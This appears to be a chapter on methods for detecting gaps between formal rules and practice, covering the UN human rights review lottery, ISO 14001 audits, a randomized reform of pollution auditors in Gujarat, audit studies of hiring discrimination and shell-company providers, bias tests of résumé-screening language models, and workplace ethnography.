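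The UN accidentally created a better test through the Universal Periodic Review, which it set up in 2006. Under the review, every member state answers questions and receives recommendations from other states about its human rights record. To treat countries equally, the Human Rights Council drew lots in September 2007 to decide the order of the reviews. In *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, Schmidt (2025) used this lottery to compare countries under review with those not under review between 2008 and 2020. The comparison also avoids much of the problem of drifting standards, because a change that affects all countries in a given year affects both groups.

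The lottery was not perfectly random. The council drew separately within regions, which is not a problem. But for 56 states that were serving on the council or about to join it, their terms of membership determined the review year. Switzerland and Colombia volunteered to go early, and the council postponed Haiti's review after the 2010 earthquake.

| Action by a government in a given year | Not under review | Under review |
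|---|---|---|
| Grants an amnesty to political opponents | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Begins prosecuting officials for abuses, after a year with no prosecutions | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Creates a truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% |

Schmidt uses the amnesties to measure releases of political prisoners, although an amnesty can also cover rebels who are still at large. Governments under review were also less likely to pardon their own officials for past abuses. None of these changes appeared in the years before a review or lasted into the years after it.

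The percentages are based on few events. Only one country created a truth commission in a year when it was under review, but at the usual rate about seven would have. Schmidt repeated the analysis with thousands of simulated lotteries. The amnesty result held even when the simulations kept the 56 council members' review years fixed. The results for prosecutions and truth commissions changed depending on whether those years were fixed, so they are less certain.

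Reviews had no detectable effect on respect for rights itself, whether Schmidt used Fariss's corrected scores or separate measures of torture and political killings. Schmidt had predicted this, because ministers can announce an amnesty quickly but cannot easily control every police station and prison. The corrected scores may also be poorly suited to this test, because Fariss's model assumes that a country's respect for rights changes little from year to year, which smooths out the brief changes a review might cause.

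Schmidt interprets the results as reactivity, meaning that governments under scrutiny do things that look good and avoid things that might expose them. This fits the timing and the finding that the effects on amnesties and truth commissions were strongest where courts placed few limits on the executive, which can then act quickly. The responses still have value, since an amnesty frees people even if a government times it for an audience. Motives are hard to isolate. At its review in October 2013, Israel's delegation announced that the country would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Several states welcomed this, but Israel presented the release as part of its effort to reach a peace agreement.

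The missing truth commissions may matter more than the extra amnesties to anyone measuring practice. A researcher who counted amnesties and prosecutions in review years would conclude that governments had become more accountable, and would overestimate their accountability in other years. Truth commissions uncover past abuses, and the compilers of event records use their findings to update the data. If reviews discourage governments from creating these commissions, they reduce the evidence available to later researchers, including the kind Fariss needed to correct the scale.

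## Environmental certificates and pollution audits

Unlike the monitors who score governments on human rights, factory auditors often depend on income from the organizations they assess. This leaves two gaps to measure, because a factory may not follow its environmental policy and its auditor may not report what the factory does. Most research on ISO 14001, a widely used environmental management standard, has examined only the factories, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also tested the auditors.

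### What an ISO 14001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. To be certified, a company must identify how its operations affect the environment, adopt a policy with objectives and targets, build the policy into everyday work, monitor the results and correct failures. An auditor from an outside certification body then checks that it has done so. *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* (Iatridis and Kesidou, 2018) reports that more than 285,000 companies had adopted the standard.

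An ISO 14001 certificate covers a company's environmental management system, not the amount it pollutes. *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2008) points out that a certified company does not have to publish its environmental performance or do better than the law requires. A certified paper mill that obeyed the law and followed its own system could meet the standard while discharging five times as much waste per ton of paper as an uncertified mill, which would be a means–ends gap.

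The auditor must have no affiliation with the company, according to *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025), a study of multinational companies. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that most markets for outside audits work this way, and that this gives auditors a reason to be lenient. An auditor may lose a client by refusing a certificate, and may attract more clients by being known as lenient.

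Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The same question about who pays arises with the audits that New York City requires of hiring algorithms.

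### Using the system or passing the audit

Iatridis and Kesidou call implementation symbolic when a company leaves the system out of its daily routines or follows only parts of it, then tries to produce the evidence at the last minute to pass the annual audit. The auditor may then see a complete set of documents that nobody has used since the previous visit.

*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) examines the gap between formal policy and practice in a case study of nine certified Canadian organizations. In most of them, daily practices remained somewhat decoupled from the written system, and employees generally had only a vague understanding of it. Boiral describes much of the behavior as ceremonial, meant to give the appearance of conformity. But rigorous compliance often brought real improvements, mainly technical and administrative ones.

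Yin and Schmeidler summarize four approaches that Boiral distinguished among organizations holding the same certificate. In organizations with "ritual" or "decoupled" integration, managers did little with the requirements and few employees took part. In those with "mobilized" or "proactive" integration, employees and production managers applied the standard, and environmental practices changed. Nine cases are too few to show how common each approach is, and a case study may miss what a researcher working alongside the staff would notice.

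Yin and Schmeidler analyzed a much broader survey, which a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School had sent to every facility in the United States with an ISO 14001 certificate. Facilities reported how far they had integrated the standard into daily operations and whether they had added performance management, such as setting specific goals and regularly measuring progress towards them. Their answers varied widely. Facilities that had done more of either were more likely to report that their environmental performance had improved and that certification had contributed.

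The survey's weakness is that the facilities rated both their own use of the standard and their own reductions in pollution. An environmental manager who is proud of the system may overstate both, and enough such managers would produce the correlation even if pollution had not changed anywhere. The survey is better evidence that certified facilities differ in how they use the standard, since managers have little reason to understate their use.

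Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, avoided part of this problem by using emissions data. Their sample was 72 American facilities, and they measured environmental performance with an index of toxic chemical emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database. (Facilities supply those figures too, but under a legal duty and not in answer to questions about ISO 14001.) They then compared certified facilities with uncertified ones, separating the certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard:

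| Certified facilities | Environmental performance compared with uncertified facilities |
|---|---|
| All | No significant difference |
| Low-quality implementers | No significant difference |
| High-quality implementers | Better |

A customer who knew only that a facility held a certificate would therefore know little about its emissions. The result is weaker evidence about whether the standard works. With 72 facilities divided into groups, a researcher could easily miss a moderate difference, so "no significant difference" does not mean the groups were equal. The facilities that implemented the standard well may also have had careful managers and low emissions before they applied for a certificate.

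Because certification is voluntary, this kind of selection bias affects nearly all the research on ISO 14001, and its direction is hard to predict. In Greece, for example, the number of certificates rose from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013, during a severe economic crisis. Iatridis and Kesidou interviewed people at 45 certified Greek firms and found that weak outside pressure had allowed some to adopt the standard for show. Others implemented it in earnest because they wanted to stand out in export markets or save money. A comparison of certified and uncertified Greek firms would group both kinds of certified firm together.

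### What happens to emissions at certified companies

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* reviews 16 earlier studies that used quantitative measures of environmental impact. Eight found that certified companies or facilities did better or improved, six found no significant relationship, and two had mixed results. Four of the six that found no significant relationship were simple comparisons of averages, with samples of only 72 to 126 firms or facilities. But King and colleagues also found no relationship, with data on 7,899 American facilities. One of the favorable studies reported that 75% of 264 certified plants had cut their toxic emissions after adopting the standard. It had no uncertified plants for comparison, so the cuts may have had nothing to do with certification.

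The 2025 study adds 512 multinational companies outside the service sector, which its researchers followed from 2013 to 2022. They did not just divide companies into certified and uncertified. They used the share of each company's facilities that held a certificate, which averaged 51%. In simplified form, their main model is:

outcome this year = δ × outcome last year + β × share of facilities certified + controls + error

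β is the change in the same year when a company goes from having no certified facilities to having all of them certified, and δ measures how much of last year's outcome carries over. The researchers used logarithms for all the outcomes except the renewable share. Converted back, the estimates are:

| Outcome | Same-year change |
|---|---|
| Energy used per unit of output | 16% lower |
| Greenhouse gases per unit of energy used | 13% lower |
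| Renewable share of energy | 5.5 percentage points higher |
| Greenhouse gases per unit of non-renewable energy | No detectable change |

The last two rows suggest that certified companies moved towards renewable energy and did not burn fossil fuels any more cleanly.

These estimates need some caution. The standard formula for the long-run effect in a model like this is β ÷ (1 − δ). For energy use, β is −0.179 and δ is 0.966, which gives −5.3 on the logarithmic scale, or a cut of more than 99%, which no company could achieve by certifying its factories. The long-run calculation is extremely sensitive to small errors when δ is so close to 1, and this implausible result is also a reason to doubt the precision of the same-year figures.

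The data also come from the companies' own reports and regulatory filings, compiled in a commercial database. The researchers included only companies with at least four consecutive years of data on key variables, which may favor firms that take reporting seriously. Because companies choose whether to certify, the researchers used each company's earlier values to help predict its current level of certification. This removes differences between companies that stay constant over time, but it may not remove the effect of changes such as a new chief executive who spends several years both certifying factories and cutting energy use.

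### Plants that chose their own auditors

In Gujarat, researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements at the same plants. The state's High Court created an audit system for heavily polluting plants in 1996. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

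The rules included several safeguards, but each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Low audit fees were an early sign of trouble. Among plants that kept the old system and reported paying for an audit, the average fee was about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the required samples. Comparing the price of a check with the cost of doing it properly is an easy way to test whether it is being carried out as required, and it can be done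 without access to the work.

The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), a group of industrialists sued in 2005 to end the audits, arguing in part that the regulator had never done anything with them. The High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the regulator to use the reports.

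By then Duflo and colleagues were already working with the regulator on an experiment. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a reformed audit system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
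- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### How the back-checks worked

The back-checks in Gujarat, which repeated some of the auditors' measurements, went as follows:

1. The auditor visited the plant on a date arranged in advance, took samples and reported the readings.
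2. The researchers selected readings at random for a back-check. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
3. Staff from an engineering college went to the plant unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor. They measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
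4. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated a standardized difference:

   d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

5. They averaged d across the water pollutants and then across the air pollutants. The mean of these two averages was the auditor's score.

Suppose an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles per cubic meter of air from a boiler chimney, the back-check finds 220, and the standard deviation is 100. Then d is −0.8. The auditor may still have been honest, because the boiler may have been burning dirtier fuel on the second visit. But over many plants, an honest auditor's readings should be too high about as often as they are too low. A score well below zero means the auditor's readings are usually lower than the back-checks.

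Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or tying their pay to the results. These checks measured ordinary practice, but the sample was not perfectly representative because the researchers prioritized plants whose auditors also worked in the reformed system.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% were above it. In the back-checks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

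A cluster of readings just below a legal limit is suspicious, but it can have innocent causes. Plants might spend just enough on pollution control to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. The back-checks would have shown the same cluster in either case, but they did not, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had been making up readings.

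The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who does not want to pay for a measurement can write down a figure slightly below the limit for any plant, which would hide good performance as well as bad.

Anyone with the reports can look for a cluster like this without visiting a plant. This test works best for deciding where to send the back-checkers, partly because auditors who knew about it could easily avoid a cluster by spreading their invented readings over a wider range.

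Across all pollutants, the results were approximately:

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | Reformed system: auditors | Reformed system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings at or below the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 36.7% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 9.4% |

Under the old system, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than back-checkers found it. The reform reduced this difference to about 5 points. Some false reporting probably remained, since auditors under the reform still reported readings just below the limit almost twice as often as back-checkers found them.

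Reactivity by the plants could explain part of the difference under the old system. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day, whereas the back-checkers arrived unannounced. Even an honest auditor would then record lower readings than the back-checker. But plants in the reformed system also knew the date of the auditor's visit, and the difference nearly disappeared in that system. Preparing for the visit also would not explain why readings clustered just under the limit.

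### The same auditors reported differently

Duflo and colleagues could test whether the reform worked by attracting more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants in the reformed system than at plants that had hired them directly. This is strong evidence that the firms were responding to incentives, so extra training is unlikely to solve the problem. The difference is in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12) when the comparison also adjusts for the back-check readings.

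Auditors under the old system also seem to have learned from the back-checks. Those who had recently been back-checked began to report more accurately, even though nobody had told them that back-checks were possible at those plants. This improved the reports but complicated the research, because measuring ordinary practice had started to change it.

Back-checks are also limited to plants that filed a report. About 30% of plants in the sample filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. If so, the reports the regulator received would have made plants as a group look cleaner than they were, even if no auditor had altered a reading.

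### Effects on pollution

To avoid relying on audit reports, the researchers measured pollution themselves about six months after the last audits, including at plants that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution (0.30), and the fall in air pollution (0.05) was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

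The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many were still over the limit afterwards. A researcher who looked only at how many plants complied would have concluded that the reform had no effect on pollution.

The regulator's enforcement practice probably explains this pattern. According to its records, it used its harshest measures, closure warnings and disconnection from utilities, in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants with readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of its actions against those over 10 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The reform narrowed the gap between what plants emitted and what auditors reported, but it did not address a separate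 gap, the regulator's tolerance of smaller violations.

The estimated average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. They defended the 0.21 figure on the grounds that those plants had a record of violations and high readings for other pollutants too.

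### A reform in four parts

The experiment tested random assignment, fixed pay, back-checks and accuracy bonuses together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could return higher pay to the plant as a side payment. Back-checks without random assignment would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor.

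The bonuses are a partial exception because they began only in the second year. The pollution levels that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while those reported at other plants did not. This suggests the bonuses mattered. However, the researchers also applied the scoring formula to the first year's readings to show auditors how it measured accuracy, so some of the jump may have come from that feedback rather than the money.

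The experiment's main contribution is its estimate of how much more honest auditors are when the plants they audit do not choose or pay them, since the direction of the effect may seem obvious. The estimate may not apply elsewhere. The old system in Gujarat was so weak that many auditors had probably skipped some measurements altogether, which left unusual room for improvement. The same reform might change less in a market where most auditors take the measurements and only slightly distort the results.

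Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300. These figures leave out some of what plants spent on cutting pollution. They warn that the results might fade after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Which parts India kept

Gujarat changed its audit rules in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network Duflo and colleagues belong to, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, from one of the experiment's funders, lists the same two changes. J-PAL's account of the statewide system does not mention back-checks or accuracy bonuses, and gives no figures on false reporting since the change. If Gujarat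 left out the back-checks and bonuses, the experiment does not show that its current system works, because the researchers never tested random assignment and fixed fees without back-checks.

J-PAL also states that plants in the experiment cut air and water pollution by 28%. This goes further than the original article, which reported clear evidence of a fall only for all pollutants combined and little sign of a fall in air pollution.

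Three of the four researchers later worked with Anant Sudarshan and the regulator to test a market in emissions permits in Surat, where factories had installed sensors that send live readings of particle emissions. A random half of 344 factories joined the market, and J-PAL reports that they polluted 20% to 30% less than the rest. Factories in both groups already had sensors, so the result measures the effect of the market rather than better monitoring. Sensors reduce the need for visiting auditors, but someone still has to check that they work.

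India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment of auditors nationwide in its Environment Audit Rules that August. The rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project they audit, and they leave fees to later guidelines. They may also contain a loophole, because one rule requires random assignment but the list of auditors' duties includes audits assigned by the company behind a project.

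An agency chosen by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change will monitor the auditors' performance. Its listed duties do not include repeating the auditors' measurements, although guidelines could still add this. On December 30, 2025, the ministry was still choosing the agency and had just published a list of eligible bidders.

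## Fictitious applicants and customers

The engineers who rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat arrived unannounced, but plant managers could see who they were. In an audit study, which involves no actual auditors, researchers pose as applicants or customers, which avoids most reactivity. The method suits policies on how to treat strangers, such as a promise to hire without regard to race or a duty to check a customer's identity.

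### How a matched test works

Researchers call the test a correspondence test when they apply in writing. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the design famous in 2004 by answering job advertisements with résumés that had distinctively white or Black names. A typical test goes as follows:

1. Write pairs of résumés with similar education and experience.
2. Assign one name in each pair at random, so that any remaining difference between the résumés is equally likely to help either group.
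3. Send both résumés to the same vacancy, usually a day or more apart.
4. Count how many applicants in each group the employers contact.

In an invented test of 500 vacancies, the results might be:

| | Black applicant called | Black applicant not called |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant called | 30 | 30 |
| White applicant not called | 10 | 430 |

Employers called 60 white applicants (12%) and 40 Black applicants (8%), a gap of 4 percentage points. If the two sets of résumés had gone to different vacancies, the standard error of that gap would be:

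√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 500 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.3 to 7.7 points, so the gap would only just be distinguishable from zero. But each pair went to the same vacancy, and only the 40 vacancies that treated the two applicants differently contribute to the gap. The standard error for paired data is:

√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 0.0125, or 1.25 points

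Pairing the applicants narrows the interval to between 1.5 and 6.5 points, because conditions at a vacancy affect both of them. If the vacancy is already filled, for example, neither gets a call. With only 125 vacancies, the standard error would double to 2.5 points, and the same 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### Employers that promise diversity

Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016), in *Whitened résumés*, used an audit study to compare what employers said about diversity with how they treated applicants. They began by interviewing university students from racial minorities. Some removed or toned down racial cues in their résumés, a practice the researchers called whitening. An applicant named Lei might use the name Luke, or a Black student might leave out membership of a Black student association. Others refused to do this.

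In a laboratory experiment, minority job seekers whitened their résumés less when the employer presented itself as valuing diversity. To test whether that trust was justified, the researchers then sent résumés from fictitious Black and Asian applicants to 1,600 entry-level vacancies in 16 American metropolitan areas. Each résumé was unaltered or had a whitened name, whitened experience, or both.

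Employers called back about 25% of Black applicants whose résumés had both the name and experience whitened, and 10% of those with unaltered résumés. The figures for Asian applicants were 21% and 11.5%. The gap was no smaller among employers that said they valued diversity in their advertisements.

A diversity statement could therefore harm the people who believe it. Suppose 60% of Black applicants whiten their résumés for an ordinary employer but only 30% do so for one with a diversity statement. At the callback rates above, they would hear back from 19% of ordinary employers and 14.5% of those with a statement, even though both kinds of employer treat a given résumé the same way.

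Employers chose whether to make a diversity statement, so the comparison cannot show what effect a statement has. This matters little to an applicant, who needs to know whether the statement predicts fair treatment. The sample size is a bigger limitation. If the 1,600 résumés were divided evenly among the four versions and the two kinds of employer, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps would be roughly 5 points. Employers with diversity statements could therefore have had a gap several points smaller that was undetectable in a sample of this size, though they are unlikely to have eliminated a gap that averaged about 12 points.

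### Testing one company many times

A single matched pair provides almost no evidence about a particular employer. An employer that picked a quarter of applicants at random would call the white applicant but not the other in 19% of pairs (0.25 × 0.75). Researchers have to test a company repeatedly to determine whether it discriminates.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent fictitious applications to 108 of the country's largest employers. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent up to four pairs of applications per job, for a total of 83,643 applications. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard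 error of 0.17.

Some companies' gaps would look larger than others by luck alone. The researchers removed this noise with a correction that is approximately:

variance of true gaps = variance of measured gaps − average squared standard error

For example, if the measured gaps had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each had a standard error of 1.6, the standard deviation of the true gaps would be about 1.9 (the square root of 6.25 − 2.56). The actual estimate was also 1.9, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, while the fifth that discriminated least accounted for under 5%.

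Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favored men and others favored women. The gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. A smaller study would probably have reported no discrimination.

Naming companies also requires a safeguard against false positives. If none of the 108 companies discriminated, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about five. Kline and colleagues instead limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged companies that do not discriminate. Suppose 50 companies treat the names equally and the researchers flag every company with a p-value below 0.02. They would wrongly flag about one of those 50. If they flagged 23 companies in total, the false discovery rate would be 1 in 23, or about 4%.

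With the limit set at 5%, Kline and colleagues flagged 23 companies, which together accounted for nearly 40% of lost contacts. A company they did not flag may still discriminate. Scaling up the overall standard error gives roughly 1.8 points for a typical company (0.17 × √108), so even several hundred applications could easily miss an average-sized gap.

The differences between companies also lasted. Estimates of the gaps from the first three rounds of applications correlated at about 0.7 with the companies' underlying gaps in the last two. This suggests that the gaps reflect how a company hires and not just the habits of a few managers. Gaps were smaller at companies that called applicants back from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralized hiring, and at federal contractors, whose hiring the government can audit. Contractors may differ from other companies in other ways, but their smaller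 gap contrasts with the diversity statements, which nobody enforced.

In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same researchers sorted 97 of the companies into three grades. They withheld the companies' names until the work passed peer review.

### Asking for an untraceable company

Audit studies can also test whether businesses obey a rule about their customers. A shell company does no substantive business but can own assets and hold a bank account, which makes it useful for hiding bribes or evading tax. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, requires governments to be able to find a company's real owner. Firms that set up companies for clients are supposed to verify those clients' identities.

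Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, point out that countries adopted these standards fairly quickly but that compliance depends on the firms, whose behavior the FATF's country assessments did not test. So the researchers posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company and, in 2010 and 2011, sent 7,146 emails asking almost 3,800 providers which identity documents they needed. A provider complied fully if it asked for certified photo identification, partially if it accepted an uncertified copy, and not at all if it required no photo identification.

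Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, turned the results into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach to get an offer without identification:

count = 1 ÷ share of approaches that produce such an offer

The count was more than 25 in offshore financial centers, 12 in developing countries and around 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes many of the FATF's founders. Untraceable companies were therefore hardest to buy in the offshore centers, the places with the worst reputation.

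Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, reported a part of the project in which every customer claimed to come from a rich country with little corruption:

| Provider's response | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 33.5% | 46.6% | 55.5% |
| Asked for certified photo identification | 36.5% | about 13% | 9.6% |
| Offered a company without photo identification | 4.8% | 13.1% | 7.9% |
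| Same, as a share of replies | 7% | 25% | 18% |

Tax havens did best on every measure of compliance, but the size of the difference depends on how researchers count providers that don't reply. A provider may ignore an email because the customer looks suspicious, or because the provider is busy or serves only local clients. When Allred and colleagues sent the silent providers a harmless inquiry, fewer than 5% answered, which suggests that suspicion explained few of the non-replies. The counting method matters most in the United States, where 78% of approaches in the first round of the larger project got no reply. Offers without identification made up 9% of all approaches there but 42% of replies.

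Official ratings poorly predicted what providers did. Allred and colleagues found that the FATF's grades for its rule on identifying owners explained less than 4% of the variation in providers' compliance, and that its grades for two related rules explained almost none. Findley and colleagues found that a broader index of each country's laws explained 17%. The United States was the most important outlier, with providers much laxer than its laws would suggest.

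Ignorance of the international standards does not seem to explain the gap. About 70% of providers in a later survey did not know them, but mentioning them in the email did not raise compliance overall. Providers also did not become stricter when the customer looked more dangerous. According to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), signs that the customer might be corrupt reduced both the number of replies and the rate of compliance.

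A second round in 2020 and 2021 found little change after a decade of new laws. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers had searched more thoroughly for providers the second time, and some firms had closed, so compliance may not really have declined, but the results show no sign of improvement. Many of the new laws created public registers of owners, which often record what a company declares without checking it. For example, Britain's register included a "Mr Jesus Christ" resident in "Heaven".

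### Objections to the method

Audit studies with written applications measure callbacks rather than job offers, so they miss employers that treat applicants equally at first but discriminate at the interview. However, Kline and colleagues cite research in which unequal callbacks predicted later hiring decisions. They also note that an employer that lets perceived race affect whom it contacts has already nominally broken American civil rights law. One of the shell-company researchers had earlier pursued 45 inquiries to the final step, and no provider changed its requirements along the way.

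James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical problem. An employer with no bias can appear to favor either group. Suppose researchers send actors to interview with an employer who hires anyone above a fixed standard. The researchers match the actors on everything they can measure, but the employer also notices qualities they did not match. These average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. If the matched qualifications put everyone 1 unit below the standard, the employer will hire 16% of group A and 11% of group B. If they put everyone 1 unit above it, the employer will hire 84% of group A and 89% of group B.

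Written applications remove the actors, but employers may still assume that unstated abilities vary more in one group. The economist David Neumark showed that researchers can estimate and correct for this, under some assumptions, by varying the quality of the résumés. The problem also matters less for measuring compliance than for studying psychology, since an employer that rejects Black applicants based on a belief about how much their abilities vary is still treating them differently because of race. But the measured gap may not apply to candidates who are stronger or weaker than the ones the researchers invented.

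Names may suggest social class as well as race. Kline and colleagues compared employers' responses to different first names within each race and sex and found no differences they could distinguish from chance. This makes class a less likely explanation for the racial gap, although the test could have missed small differences.

The ethical objection is that the people tested never agreed to take part. Allred and colleagues estimated that a provider spent 5 to 10 minutes on a reply, which comes to 100 to 200 hours for roughly 1,200 replies. They argued that this was a small burden compared with the harm that untraceable companies do, and that providers would not have answered honestly if they had known about the study. The method is harder to defend for job applications, because employers contacted Kline and colleagues' applicants about 20,000 times, and some may have called fewer real people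 as a result.

Allred and colleagues removed all identifying information to protect the providers, but regulators and job seekers need to know which firms broke the rules. Publishing names seems easier to justify for large employers that researchers have tested hundreds of times than for a small firm that answered one email.

### Testing software that screens résumés

Language models now read job applications, and researchers can test them without deceiving anyone. Researchers can also give a model the same résumé thousands of times, changing only the name, whereas a human recruiter would notice the repetition. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes running such tests alongside an employer's application system, so that an auditor can examine individual decisions as well as group averages.

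Researchers can also run the same test on successive models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied Kline and colleagues' design to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs of résumés per model for race. The only model from 2023 favored white names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. Newer models did not show this pattern, and several leaned slightly the other way. An audit of one model may therefore no longer apply once the employer switches to a newer one.

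Equal treatment does not show that a system works. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that some appeared neutral because they could not meaningfully tell candidates apart. A program that scored every résumé 7 out of 10 would pass any test of racial bias. Auditors therefore need résumés of clearly different quality as well as matched ones. Planted test cases can check a human reviewer in much the same way.

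The way researchers signal an applicant's background can also change the result, according to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a test of race alone may miss bias against particular combinations of traits.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines how hiring models with similar biases can shut the same people out of many jobs, a risk that tests of separate employers were not designed to measure. If ten employers each reject half of all applicants independently, about 1 applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, half of applicants could be rejected everywhere.

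Testing a model in isolation leaves out the employer's instructions and cutoff score, and the recruiter who sees the results. Sending fictitious applications to real vacancies tests the whole process and lets researchers compare employers that use the same software. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, 83 of the 108 companies used an outside hiring platform. The article reports that differences between platforms explained only 0.1% of the variation in racial gaps, but this appears to be a decimal error, because its own figures imply about 10%. Even at about 10%, most of the variation comes from the companies themselves, though the applications were sent before employers could use today's language models.

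## Watching rules in use in a gypsum plant and a school

An audit study can show how an organization treats strangers, but many rules don't involve them. A fictitious customer cannot find out whether miners follow a safety procedure or whether teachers use the official curriculum in everyday lessons. Ethnographers study this kind of practice by spending months or years inside an organization, watching people work and asking them about it.

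Ethnography includes a good deal of interviewing. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, describe its classic form, in which a fieldworker stays in one place for a long time, asks members to explain their rules and customs, watches how they use them, and asks more questions about anything still puzzling. A study of decoupling needs both interviews and observation, because a fieldworker has to know what people think a rule requires to notice that they do something else.

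### Three kinds of rule in one plant

Between 1948 and 1951, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner and a team of students studied an American gypsum company's plant, which had a mine and a wallboard factory. They wanted to see how well Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy applied there, according to *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the study. Weber, a German sociologist, had treated written rules as a central feature of modern administration.

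The plant had a no-smoking rule, but managers let workers smoke except when the insurance company's inspector came. Gouldner, in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), called this the "mock" pattern, in which nobody enforces or obeys a rule. Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking sign is another example.

The plant's safety rules were different. Managers and workers both wanted fewer injuries, and both enforced the rules. The plant held regular safety meetings and required supervisors to report accidents. Gouldner called this the "representative" pattern.

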